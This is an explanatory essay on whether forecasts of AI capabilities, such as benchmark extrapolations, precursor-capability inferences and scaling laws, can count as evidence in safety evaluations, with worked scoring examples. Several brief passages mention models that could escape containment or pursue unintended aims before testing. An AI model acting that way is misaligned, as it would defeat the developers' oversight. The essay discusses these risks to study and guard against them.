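# Forecasts of AI capabilities as evaluation evidence

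## What a test result claims and what a forecast claims

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The companies, government institutes and outside auditors use the results to judge whether a model is safe to release and what protections it needs. Most safety assessments also contain forecasts about models that nobody has trained yet, such as how capable the next one will be or how long today's protections will be enough. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a forecast can count as scientific evidence in the way a test result does, since nobody can check a forecast when it is made.

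The two kinds of claim routinely appear together. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities that more than 100 participants discussed at a meeting in May, puts both the study of present harms and the forecasting of future ones under risk assessment. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, distinguish the two because testers can interact with an existing model but can only infer what a future model will do from the models they have.

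### The parts of each claim

A capability evaluation tests what an existing AI model can do, using a stated procedure that others could repeat. It consists of a specific model version, a set of tasks, an elicitation method, a scoring rule and the result.

Outsiders tend to overlook elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists example measures from the EU's code of practice for AI developers, including more computing time per answer, extra training on the task and "scaffolding", meaning software around the model that helps it work through a problem. The choice of elicitation method can matter more than the choice of model. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and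 Thiergart (2024) report that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common kind of software weakness) in a security benchmark. With new scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, puts the point as an equation, which in simplified form reads:

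Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

Y is the score and θ is the underlying ability, which nobody observes directly. The symbol h stands for the version of the benchmark (a standard set of tasks), p for the prompting or agent set-up, r for the computing budget, j for the judge or scoring procedure, and ε for error. A change in h, p, r or j can move the score even if the model stays the same. This is why the Singapore AI Safety Institute wants every evaluation report to document the system version, the task, the elicitation, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a risk.

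Completing a task sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but failure alone does not set an upper bound, because better elicitation might have produced a success.

A capability forecast is a claim about what an AI model will be able to do at a later date or at a larger scale. A complete forecast states a target, a date or scale, a method, a probability and resolution criteria. It resolves when people can compare it with what happened, using criteria fixed in advance. Costa describes a dated forecast as a measurement plus a target quantity, an axis of progress (such as calendar time or training compute) and a rule for when a threshold counts as crossed. The forecast therefore depends on everything the original score depended on. If the benchmark changes version before the forecast date, someone has to work out what the old score means on the new scale.

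Vague targets cause much false disagreement between forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the first existence of a capability from its wide use and from its measurable effects on society. Language models mostly drafted this RAND report, and human researchers checked and revised it. Given these distinctions, a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Forecasting platforms avoid the vagueness with precise resolution criteria, but these must describe an event that someone can verify, which is narrower than what most people mean by human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the platforms' dates too early for the broader idea.

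### Five kinds of forecast

Forecasts of AI capabilities come from quite different kinds of reasoning, and an argument against one kind may leave another untouched.

- Prediction of a larger model from smaller ones. Researchers train small models, or stop a large training run part of the way through, and project the outcome of the full run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by Biderman and colleagues, who used both methods to forecast whether a model would memorise a particular passage of its training data.
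- Extrapolation of benchmark trends. The forecaster fits a trend to past scores and carries it beyond the range in which anyone has measured anything. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, cited a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software task, in human working time, that AI systems complete with 80% success. Continued, that trend would bring projects of several hours within reach by 2027–2028.
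- Inference from missing precursor capabilities. A precursor capability is a weaker skill that assessors expect to appear before a dangerous one. If a model cannot yet write simple programs, they conclude that a somewhat larger model will not write complicated code with a hidden back door.
- Expert or crowd judgement. The forecaster asks people for probabilities and combines the answers. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues report, specialists in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. Skilled generalist forecasters gave 8%.
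- Scenarios. The authors describe several futures in detail. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has published four for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and it considers all four plausible.

Few of these are complete forecasts. The OECD scenarios have a date and fairly detailed targets but aren't ranked by likelihood, and they range from stagnation to systems that match or surpass people at cognitive work, so almost no outcome would count against the set. This isn't necessarily a defect in a planning tool. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of human-level AI in a similar way, as defence planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. An inference from missing precursors usually lacks a probability, and instead of a date it specifies an amount of further training over which the next model is supposed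 to stay safe. Predictions from smaller models are probably the easiest to complete, because the forecaster can name the model, the quantity and the size of the training run, then check the prediction when training ends.

Developers rely on "scaling laws", which relate the computing power and data used in training to measured performance. Bengio and colleagues note that these relationships have held as models grew a millionfold, but that they are patterns in past data and may fail at scales nobody has tried. Scaling laws also predict technical measures of performance, which may be weak evidence of whether a model can carry out an attack.

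### One score, three claims

Suppose a developer tests a model, M1, on 200 cybersecurity tasks, and M1 solves 120 of them. The test result is that M1 solves 60% of this task set under these conditions. Anyone with the model, the tasks and the settings can rerun the test. If the 200 tasks are a random sample from a larger pool, the 95% confidence interval for M1's success rate over the whole pool is about 53% to 67%.

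Barnett and Thiergart use a similar case and accept the inference to the pool of tasks, but they are warier of extending it to real-world attacks. Real attackers do not pick their problems from a standard test set, so the 60% applies to them only if the tasks represent real attacks well. A result's external validity is how far it holds outside the test conditions, and rerunning the same test cannot establish it.

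Now the developer adds that M2, a successor it will train next year with four times the computing power, will solve 90%. This is an open forecast, but an incomplete one. A full version might read, "We put 70% on M2 solving at least 180 of the same 200 tasks by 31 December 2027, with the same tools and the same number of attempts." By that date, M2 will either have solved that many or not. A single miss would not discredit the forecaster, because well-calibrated 70% forecasts still miss about three times in ten.

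Suppose the developer has also decided that a model becomes dangerous at 85% on this task set. It writes in its safety assessment: "M1 scored 60%, well below the danger level. The next training run is therefore safe." Only the 60% score comes from a test. The second sentence is true only if M2 stays below 85% throughout training, even under the best elicitation that anyone later applies to it, and if 85% is the right danger level. The test of M1 measured neither of these. The claim also contradicts the developer's own forecast, which put M2 at 90%, but a reader who saw only the safety assessment could not see this. If the developer had written "we put 95% on M2 staying below 85%", the conflict would be obvious, and an outside reviewer could dispute the number.

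The mistake is easy to make because the two procedures look alike during testing. As Barnett and Thiergart describe them, assessors of an existing model list the ways it could cause harm, design stand-in tasks for them, try to get the model to do the tasks, and act if it succeeds. For future models, they also choose precursor capabilities near the start and design the tasks around those. The testers then test the same model and may even run the same tasks. If the model fails, they conclude in the first procedure that it is probably harmless, and in the second that the next model probably will be.

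### Three senses of "can be checked"

People who object that forecasts cannot be checked may mean any of three things, and the answers differ.

They may mean that nobody can check the claim now. Unlike M1's score, no forecast about M2 can be checked yet, because M2 does not exist, but this is as true of a careful forecast as it is of a guess.

Whether anyone can ever check a forecast depends mostly on its wording. "At least 180 of the same 200 tasks" can be checked, but "M2 will be much better at hacking" is so vague that its author can call almost any outcome a success. Even a precise forecast can't be checked if, for example, the predicted 90% alarms the developer and it cancels M2. Some claims about existing models have a similar weakness, because no number of failed attempts proves that no elicitation method would get M1 to do a task.

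Or they may mean that nobody has checked the method on earlier cases. A method can pass that check today, even if its latest forecast will not resolve for years. If the method behind the M2 forecast had also predicted M1 from earlier models, the developer would have a track record to show, and statisticians have established ways of scoring such records. AI forecasting has little track record so far. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that none existed for forecasts based on evaluations, and that there might be too few model generations left to build one before dangerous models arrive. Two years later, Sarma and colleagues still listed the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They credit Metaculus, a public forecasting website, with good calibration on the questions that have resolved, but they do not think this guarantees accuracy about unprecedented events.

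### Why safety assessments use forecasts at all

Developers need time to build safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a government from stealing a model. An assessor who reported only test results would avoid these difficulties, but might warn developers too late. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developers' policies by an organisation that tests AI models, lists commitments to halt development if a worrying capability appears before the safeguards are ready. To avoid that halt, a developer has to start building the safeguards before the capability appears, relying on a forecast.

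Good tests can be slow as well. The most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do harm is an uplift study, in which researchers compare people who have the model with people who do not. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a large study of this kind can take months, while new models appear from week to week. It proposes a regression that estimates the uplift U from scores on public benchmarks, BM₁ to BMₙ:

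U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Researchers would fit the coefficients β to studies of older models and then enter the new model's benchmark scores. The output would estimate the result of a study that nobody has yet run, and its usefulness would depend on whether the relationship between benchmark scores and harm in older models still holds for the new one.

Some risks may also arise before there is a finished model to test. Barnett and Thiergart observe that developers accept that some systems may be unsafe even to create, because someone could steal a badly secured model or the model could escape its containment. A test after training can still come in time to prevent misuse by customers, since the developer can decline to release the model. But if the model might pursue aims its developers never intended, training it and using it inside the company could do the damage before anyone tests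 the finished model.

For these reasons, forecasts now appear in safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barnett and Thiergart find that safety cases often rest on two premises. The first is that a model that shows no dangerous capability in testing probably cannot do harm with that capability. The second is that testers will see precursors before the dangerous capability arrives, which is a forecast whether or not it is labeled as one.

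There are three main positions on how evaluations should treat forecasts. The first is to exclude them, so that an evaluation reports only what testers observed in existing models. The second is to count them as scientific evidence, provided they state probabilities and resolution criteria and come from methods that have done well on past cases. The third is to admit them as a separate kind of evidence, which assessors label as forecasts and judge by separate standards.

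## The case for excluding forecasts from evaluation evidence

People who would exclude forecasts want an evaluation to report only what testers observed in an existing model. In the example of M1 and M2, the report would give M1's 60%, along with the tasks, tools and settings, and no number for M2. The developer could still forecast M2's abilities when planning its budget or security, but nobody could cite the forecast as a finding of the evaluation.

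The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evaluation evidence is an observation that other people can repeat.
2. Nobody can observe a model that does not exist yet.
3. So nobody can verify a forecast about a future model when the forecaster makes it.
4. Developers and governments have to take the decision that the forecast informs before anyone can verify it.
5. So a forecast should not carry the weight of a test result.

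This section reconstructs the case from the work of two pairs of authors, neither of whom concludes that forecasts in general should be excluded. Barnett and Thiergart argue that assessors can only infer what a future model will do. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor provide much of the case against acting on numbers that nobody can check.

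### Which premises are facts and which are rules

Nobody can observe a future model, but only some decisions have to be made before a forecast can be checked. A developer has to decide whether to train M2 before anyone can check a forecast of M2's score. If it waits until after training to decide whether to release M2, the forecast will have resolved by then, and the developer can use the score itself.

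The definition of evaluation evidence as repeatable observation is a rule people may adopt or reject. To reach its conclusion, the numbered argument also needs an unstated rule that a claim's weight should depend on whether other people can check it before acting on it. Without that rule, the argument shows only that forecasts are unverified, which forecasters would readily admit.

There are decent reasons to exclude forecasts. The developer that forecasts M2's abilities usually wants to train M2. An outsider who distrusts the developer can rerun the test of M1 but can only inspect the reasoning behind the forecast. Courts similarly restrict hearsay, even though it is often true, because the other side cannot cross-examine a speaker who is not there.

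Narayanan and Kapoor add a political reason. They argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so it must be able to explain any probability it acts on. The need is greatest when a policy imposes large and uneven burdens, as with a ban on releasing AI models openly. They limit this argument to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. So it applies to a regulator who uses a forecast to stop a training run, but hardly to a developer who uses the same forecast to decide when to hire security staff.

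A strict rule about repeatability would also exclude some tests of existing models. Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, recommend giving AI agents long, messy tasks in the real world and studying a few attempts closely. In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store, with one manual intervention that they judged avoidable. Other researchers could try something similar, but they could not repeat the trial nearly as exactly as they could rerun 200 fixed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues also suggest that such trials can give early warning of capabilities that may soon become widespread, which is an inference about the future.

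Some claims about existing systems are harder to check than a good forecast. In May 2026, an article by Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues in the pair's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, examined Google's claim that a team of its AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92 in fees. Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs, so nobody outside the company could evaluate the claim. The repeatability rule therefore does not neatly separate existing models from future ones.

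Even if both rules are sound, the argument supports only giving forecasts less weight than test results, which an assessor could do by clearly labelling the forecasts. The case for leaving them out also requires assuming that readers will ignore the labels. Narayanan and Kapoor offer some support for this assumption. They think people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it is given as a number, because most probabilities people encounter come from a sound method. They also think people interpret the same number very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by describing herself as an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. But this anecdote about an extinction estimate doesn't show how a trained regulator would interpret a labelled forecast of a benchmark score.

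### Popper and Oreskes on prediction

In a 1948 lecture, "Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences", the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished scientific predictions from prophecies in a way that seems to favour exclusion. He argued that scientific predictions are normally conditional, such as the prediction that water in a kettle will boil if someone heats it enough, whereas prophecies are unconditional. Popper accepted that scientists can sometimes derive a prophecy by showing that the conditions hold, as astronomers do when they forecast an eclipse. But he thought this worked over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system. Human societies are not like this, and he directed the argument mainly at Marxist claims to know the course of history.

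AI development is not much like the solar system either. "If the developer trains M2 with four times the computing power and the same methods, M2 will solve 90% of the tasks" is a conditional prediction, while "An AI model will solve 90% of the tasks by the end of 2027" is unconditional. To derive the second from the first, the forecaster has to assume that the developer gets the money and the chips, that no government intervenes, and that no other company reaches 90% sooner with a better method.

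Popper also argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because we cannot know today what we will discover only tomorrow. A forecast of AI capabilities many years ahead depends on training methods that nobody has invented yet. In the same book, he warned against treating a trend as a law. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so a forecaster who extrapolates one has to show that those conditions will last.

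But Popper's views are a weak basis for excluding all forecasts. He considered a claim scientific if some possible observation could refute it, and the dated forecast that M2 will solve at least 180 of the 200 tasks easily meets that standard. His distinction counts against distant, unconditional forecasts, but much less against a developer's prediction about its next training run.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made a broader argument in "Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (*Science*, 1994). They defined verifying a model as establishing that it is true, and held that this is possible only in closed systems, such as mathematics and logic. Natural systems like groundwater are open, meaning that modellers never know all the inputs and fill the gaps with assumptions. A match between a model's output and the measurements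 only partly confirms the model. It may still be wrong, because another model could match the measurements equally well or two errors could cancel out.

The same difficulty affects capability trends. Suppose an ability starts at 1 on some scale and doubles every year, reaching 16 after four years. A curve that starts at the same point but eventually levels off at 1,000 can reach 15.8 in that time, too small a difference for any current test to detect. After twelve years, the first curve has reached 4,096 and the second about 800.

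Oreskes and her co-authors still thought such models were useful, mainly as guides to further study, for instance in exploring "what if" questions. Their argument also applies to claims about existing AI models. An assessor who infers an ability to attack real networks from a score on 200 tasks is reasoning about an open system, and nobody can verify that inference in their sense either. If unverifiable claims carried no weight, assessors could report scores but not draw conclusions from them about safety.

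### Precursors and the safety margin

Barnett and Thiergart, writing in 2024 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, are closer to how AI testing is done in practice. When testers find no precursor capabilities in the current model, the developer assumes it can safely keep scaling for a while. Ideally, each new test starts another safe period before the previous one ends. Confidence falls as the model changes further after its latest test.

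Barnett and Thiergart identify two assumptions that this method adds to those behind any test of an existing model:

- Precursor capabilities exist and testers can measure them.
- Testers can detect them before the dangerous capability emerges.

Both assumptions rely on a large enough gap in difficulty between the precursor and the dangerous capability, which developers have called a safety buffer. Barnett and Thiergart found it stated explicitly in the first safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and implied in OpenAI's policy and a later version of Anthropic's.

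The margin can be too narrow. Developers sometimes measure progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. Suppose a developer tests its models each time effective compute has grown fourfold, and effective compute doubles in the time it takes to build safeguards after a test finds a precursor. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test, so the developer can be sure of having its safeguards ready only if the gap between precursor and danger is at least 4 × 2 = 8-fold. The developer continues because it estimates that the gap is tenfold.

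It tests at 100 units of effective compute and finds nothing. The precursor appears at 110, the next test finds it at 400, and the safeguards are ready at 800. What happens depends on the true gap:

| True gap | Dangerous capability appears at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1,100 | The safeguards are ready in time |
| 6-fold | 660 | The test gives a warning, but the safeguards are late |
| 3-fold | 330 | The danger arrives before the next test |
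| None | 110 | The precursor and the danger arrive together |

With a sixfold gap, the developer could still avoid the danger by halting at 400, when the test finds the precursor, but with a threefold gap it would already have passed 330. Barnett and Thiergart describe this failure as testing too infrequently. Testing at every doubling would help, because the developer would find the precursor at 200 and could stop there.

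No testing schedule helps if the precursor and the dangerous capability appear at the same time. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a third factor could cause this, such as a new elicitation method that improves both abilities at once. They also consider a model that acquires the dangerous capability without showing the expected precursor, in which case the testers may have been watching for the wrong skill.

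The developer can choose how often to test, but it has to estimate the gap because it can't measure the gap for a particular danger until both capabilities have appeared, which is too late for a warning. Progress can also use up the margin without a larger training run. Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same computing power, and that improvements made after training can have a similar effect.

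This is a good reason to distrust a forecast that rests only on the absence of precursor capabilities. It is weaker evidence that such forecasts usually fail, because the failures Barnett and Thiergart describe are hypothetical. They cite no case where a developer relied on a precursor and then missed a dangerous capability.

Their conclusion is also weaker than the claim that forecasting is unscientific. They write that evaluations "currently cannot make reliable predictions" about the specific capabilities of future systems. They call this limitation fundamental only within the current paradigm, in which researchers measure capabilities from observed behaviour, and they want more research that might lead beyond it. In the meantime, they recommend that developers commit to halting at conservative limits, and that the commitments cover predictions about future models as well as tests of existing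 ones. Anyone who wanted to exclude forecasts entirely would have to reject that recommendation.

### Probabilities without a method

Barnett and Thiergart discuss forecasts that testers draw from a model. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss people's estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. They find nothing that could lead a sceptic to accept such an estimate.

An insurer can justify its estimate of a driver's accident risk with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no reference class is perfect and that the difference is one of degree. But they think extinction from AI is much less like any past event than even the collapse of the Soviet Union was. Forecasters have tried comparing it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether people will build a superintelligent AI or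 lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused human extinction, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain's, but that assumption is much shakier than those behind the asteroid estimates, and the resulting figures don't address loss of control.

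That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The general forecasters' median was 0.38%.

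Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot show which forecasters to trust about very rare events. They support this with a calculation about two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below a floor ε, here 1%. G therefore overstates every risk smaller than 1%, sometimes enormously.

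Only a fraction ε of the events falls below the floor. F's advantage on those events under the logarithmic score, a standard way of scoring probabilities, averages about ε, so its advantage across all events averages about ε². The scores also vary by chance, with a variance of about 0.1 per event, so the noise in the average after N events is about √(0.1/N). Detecting F's advantage requires this noise to be well below ε², so the N needed is proportional to 1/ε⁴. With a 1% floor, that is around a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the N needed is proportional to 1/ε⁶, or around a trillion forecasts with the same floor.

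These figures assume that F and G predict different events. If they predicted the same events, their scores would be identical on 99% of them, and most of the noise would cancel. The same kind of calculation then gives roughly a hundred thousand forecasts under either score. That is far fewer than a trillion but many more than anyone is likely to make, so the objection still holds for extinction risk.

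### How much of this applies to capabilities

Much of the argument doesn't apply to forecasts of capabilities. M1 and the models before it are a rough reference class for M2. A claim that something is 70% likely is also far easier to check than a claim about a one-in-a-million event. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% to events that happen only 70% of the time. After 30 such forecasts, about 21 events will have happened instead of the 27 the forecaster expected. If the events were independent, that difference would usually be enough to reveal the overconfidence. But AI forecasts are often linked, because one unexpected breakthrough can make many of them wrong at once.

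Narayanan and Kapoor accept this difference. They see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, and think that someone who has predicted past milestones well is more likely to predict future ones. They question instead how much these forecasts matter to policy. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question's terms defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96%, but thought that exam results were too poor a guide to real work for the forecast to matter much to policy.

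A forecast of M2's benchmark score can avoid most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections, but a forecast that would settle whether M2 is safe often can't, because it may have to give a very small probability. A developer might write, for example, that there is only a 0.1% chance that M2 will be able to help someone cause a mass-casualty attack. Possibly no model has ever done this, in which case earlier generations provide no direct cases, and no realistic track record would show whether the right figure is 0.1% or 1%.

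They have kept to this position since. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, still placed the 2024 piece among the foundational ones in August 2026. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, repeats the argument and defines a "speculative" risk as one where people do not know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through further observation or research. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The essay puts catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful aims of its own, in the same category. It treats missing evidence as a reason to fund research and monitor AI use, and calls on governments to do both.

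Kapoor and Narayanan's more recent work leaves some room for acting on forecasts. In a May 2026 essay, they write that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than restrictions based on demonstrated harm, but that precaution is sometimes warranted. In a keynote that July, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended their general framework "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves.

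A person can also share their doubts about the numbers and still want to use expert judgement. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic risk from AI and that experts often fill the gap with guesses, but he says these guesses may be the best evidence available. He proposes giving analysts more ways to describe uncertainty than a single probability.

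### Opposite policies from the same premise

The premise that nobody can reliably forecast dangerous capabilities does not favour either caution or speed. Narayanan and Kapoor use their version of it in the 2024 essay to argue that governments should reject limits on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Someone who takes this view can let development continue and respond to harm once tests or incidents demonstrate it.

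Barnett and Thiergart draw nearly the opposite lesson. If testers cannot forecast a danger, a test may find it too late, so waiting for evaluations to reveal it may be dangerous. They think an evaluation can indicate the latest point at which a developer must act, but that developers and governments should often act earlier. Others could go further and argue that developers should halt before any test shows a problem. Tests may also be getting worse at showing that a model is still safe. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks half the time, but the upper end of the 95% confidence range was 60 hours.

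The two sides disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict freedom, while Barnett and Thiergart want a developer that has crossed a limit to stop until it can make a principled case for safety. A reader commenting on the 2024 essay asked the obvious question of how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if that risk is so uncertain.

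Excluding forecasts from the evaluation of M1 would not settle this dispute. It would remove both the critic's warning that M2 will reach 90% and the developer's assurance that M2 will stay below the danger level of 85%, leaving both sides with M1's score of 60%. People would still disagree about whether to let the developer train M2, because some require proof of danger before stopping a training run and others require proof of safety before starting one.

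## The case for counting forecasts as scientific evidence

People who would count forecasts as evidence argue that a scientific claim must be testable, but need not be verified on the day it is made. They therefore reject the rule that evidence must be something others can observe and repeat today. Einstein calculated in 1915 how far the sun's gravity bends starlight, and his figure was scientific even though astronomers had to wait for the eclipse of 1919 to measure it. A measurement could prove the dated forecast of M2's score wrong, just as one could have proved Einstein's figure wrong.

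Testability makes a forecast a scientific claim but gives no one a reason to believe it. "M2 will solve none of the tasks" is just as testable, and almost certainly false. Einstein's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight was credible before it was tested in 1919 partly because the same theory had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Defenders of forecasts therefore also need to check the forecasting method in advance. We trust a thermometer's reading of a new patient because thermometers of that kind have been right before, and on this view a forecast deserves trust when its method has been right before.

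The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social sciences, prediction in* (1998) describes true predictions as a test of the beliefs behind them. The timing of a prediction also matters. The book chapter *The paradox of predictivism* opens with a person choosing between two financial advisers. Both can explain the past five years of price movements in detail, but only one gave the explanation before the five years began. Most people would prefer that adviser, because the other could have tried many explanations and kept the one that fitted. Registering a forecast, which means recording it with a date before the outcome is known, lets a forecaster show that it was not fitted to the outcome afterwards.

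### Scoring a set of forecasts

The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, p is the stated probability and o is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the mean of the squared differences over N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the developer made three forecasts about M2, and they have now resolved:

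| Forecast | p | Did it happen? | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 solves at least 180 of the 200 tasks | 0.7 | Yes | 0.09 |
| M2 solves every task within ten attempts | 0.9 | No | 0.81 |
| M2 uses less computing power per task than M1 | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

The mean score is about 0.31, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Nearly all of it comes from one confident forecast that was wrong. If M2 had solved every task within ten attempts, the developer would have scored about 0.05 and looked excellent. Three forecasts are far too few to judge a forecaster, since one outcome can change the score this much.

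The Brier score also rewards honesty. A developer that believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if it forecasts 70%. Exaggerating to 100% worsens the expected score to 0.30, and hedging at 50% worsens it to 0.25.

A hundred 70% forecasts test a forecaster much better than one does, because a single miss is easy to excuse. If the events are independent and the forecaster is well calibrated, about 70 of them should happen, and the number should fall between 61 and 79 about 95% of the time. If only 50 happen, the forecaster is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would get a result that low less than once in ten thousand times.

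When forecasts are linked, as those about AI often are, a reckless forecaster can look better than an honest one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who has to answer many questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election is a toss-up. Suppose every answer depends on who wins. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler picks a winner and answers as if the result were certain, scoring either 0 or 1. The gambler's average score is worse, at 0.5, but half the time the gambler scores 0 and ranks first.

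### Checking a method on the past

Waiting for a hundred forecasts to resolve can take years. A backtest gets some of the same information sooner, by giving a method only the data up to a past date and comparing its output with what followed. For a method that predicts benchmark scores, it would go roughly like this:

1. Choose a cut-off, such as the end of 2024, and remove everything later.
2. Fix the method completely, including which curve it fits and how it turns errors into probabilities.
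3. Forecast the scores of models that came out in 2025.
4. Compare the forecasts with the real scores, and with those of a simple rival, such as "next year's gain will equal last year's".
5. Move the cut-off and repeat.

The rival matters because a method can look accurate in a period when almost any upward line would have done well.

Later data can easily leak into a backtest by accident and make it worthless. A 2025 score might be left in the 2024 data or, less obviously, a researcher working in 2026 might choose a method already knowing the 2025 results. Suppose the researcher tries 20 kinds of curve, and each has a one-in-ten chance of landing close to the true score by luck. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one curve does so is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Publishing only that curve would give a useless method an impressive record. When a language model makes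 the forecasts, its training data or search tools may also contain the answer. They may contain other people's forecasts too, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that the model can copy these.

Researchers can also hold back the largest models instead of the latest ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a formula for results after further training, fitted to models with 20 million, 50 million, 200 million and 680 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers removed each size in turn, refitted everything and predicted the missing runs. They regard the error for the 680-million-parameter models as their best estimate of the formula's error at the top of its range, and expect at least that much error in their predictions for models with one or two billion parameters. Safety assessments would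 be better if developers stated a similar minimum expected error for their own forecasts.

### GPT-4's registered predictions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example of a developer predicting a large model's performance in advance. Tuning GPT-4 by trial and error would have been too expensive, so OpenAI wanted to know how the model would turn out before paying for the whole training run. It made two kinds of prediction from smaller models trained in similar ways.

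The first concerned the final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI fitted the curve

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

to the smaller models, where C is the computing power used in training and c is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The models behind this fit used no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run had started, without using any partial results, and the final loss on a collection of its own code landed very near the curve.

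The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. Here the gap was smaller, since the models used up to a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged it over a set of problems P, and fitted

−E_P[log(pass rate)] = αC⁻ᵏ

The quantity on the left is zero if the model always passes and grows as it fails more often. Suppose it is 2.0 for a model with a ten-thousandth of the target's computing power and 1.4 for one with a thousandth, a fall of 30% for a tenfold increase. Three more tenfold increases reach the target and bring the quantity to 1.4 × 0.7³, or about 0.48. Converted back to pass rates (strictly, geometric averages), these values are 14% and 25% for the two smaller models and 62% for the target. If the true fall per step were 25%, the target's pass rate would be 55%, and if it were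 35%, the pass rate would be 68%. A small error in the slope therefore changes the forecast noticeably but does not ruin it.

OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training finished, using only information available before training. It divided the problems into six groups by difficulty and published a graph for the third easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. It reports that the predictions for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, and that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

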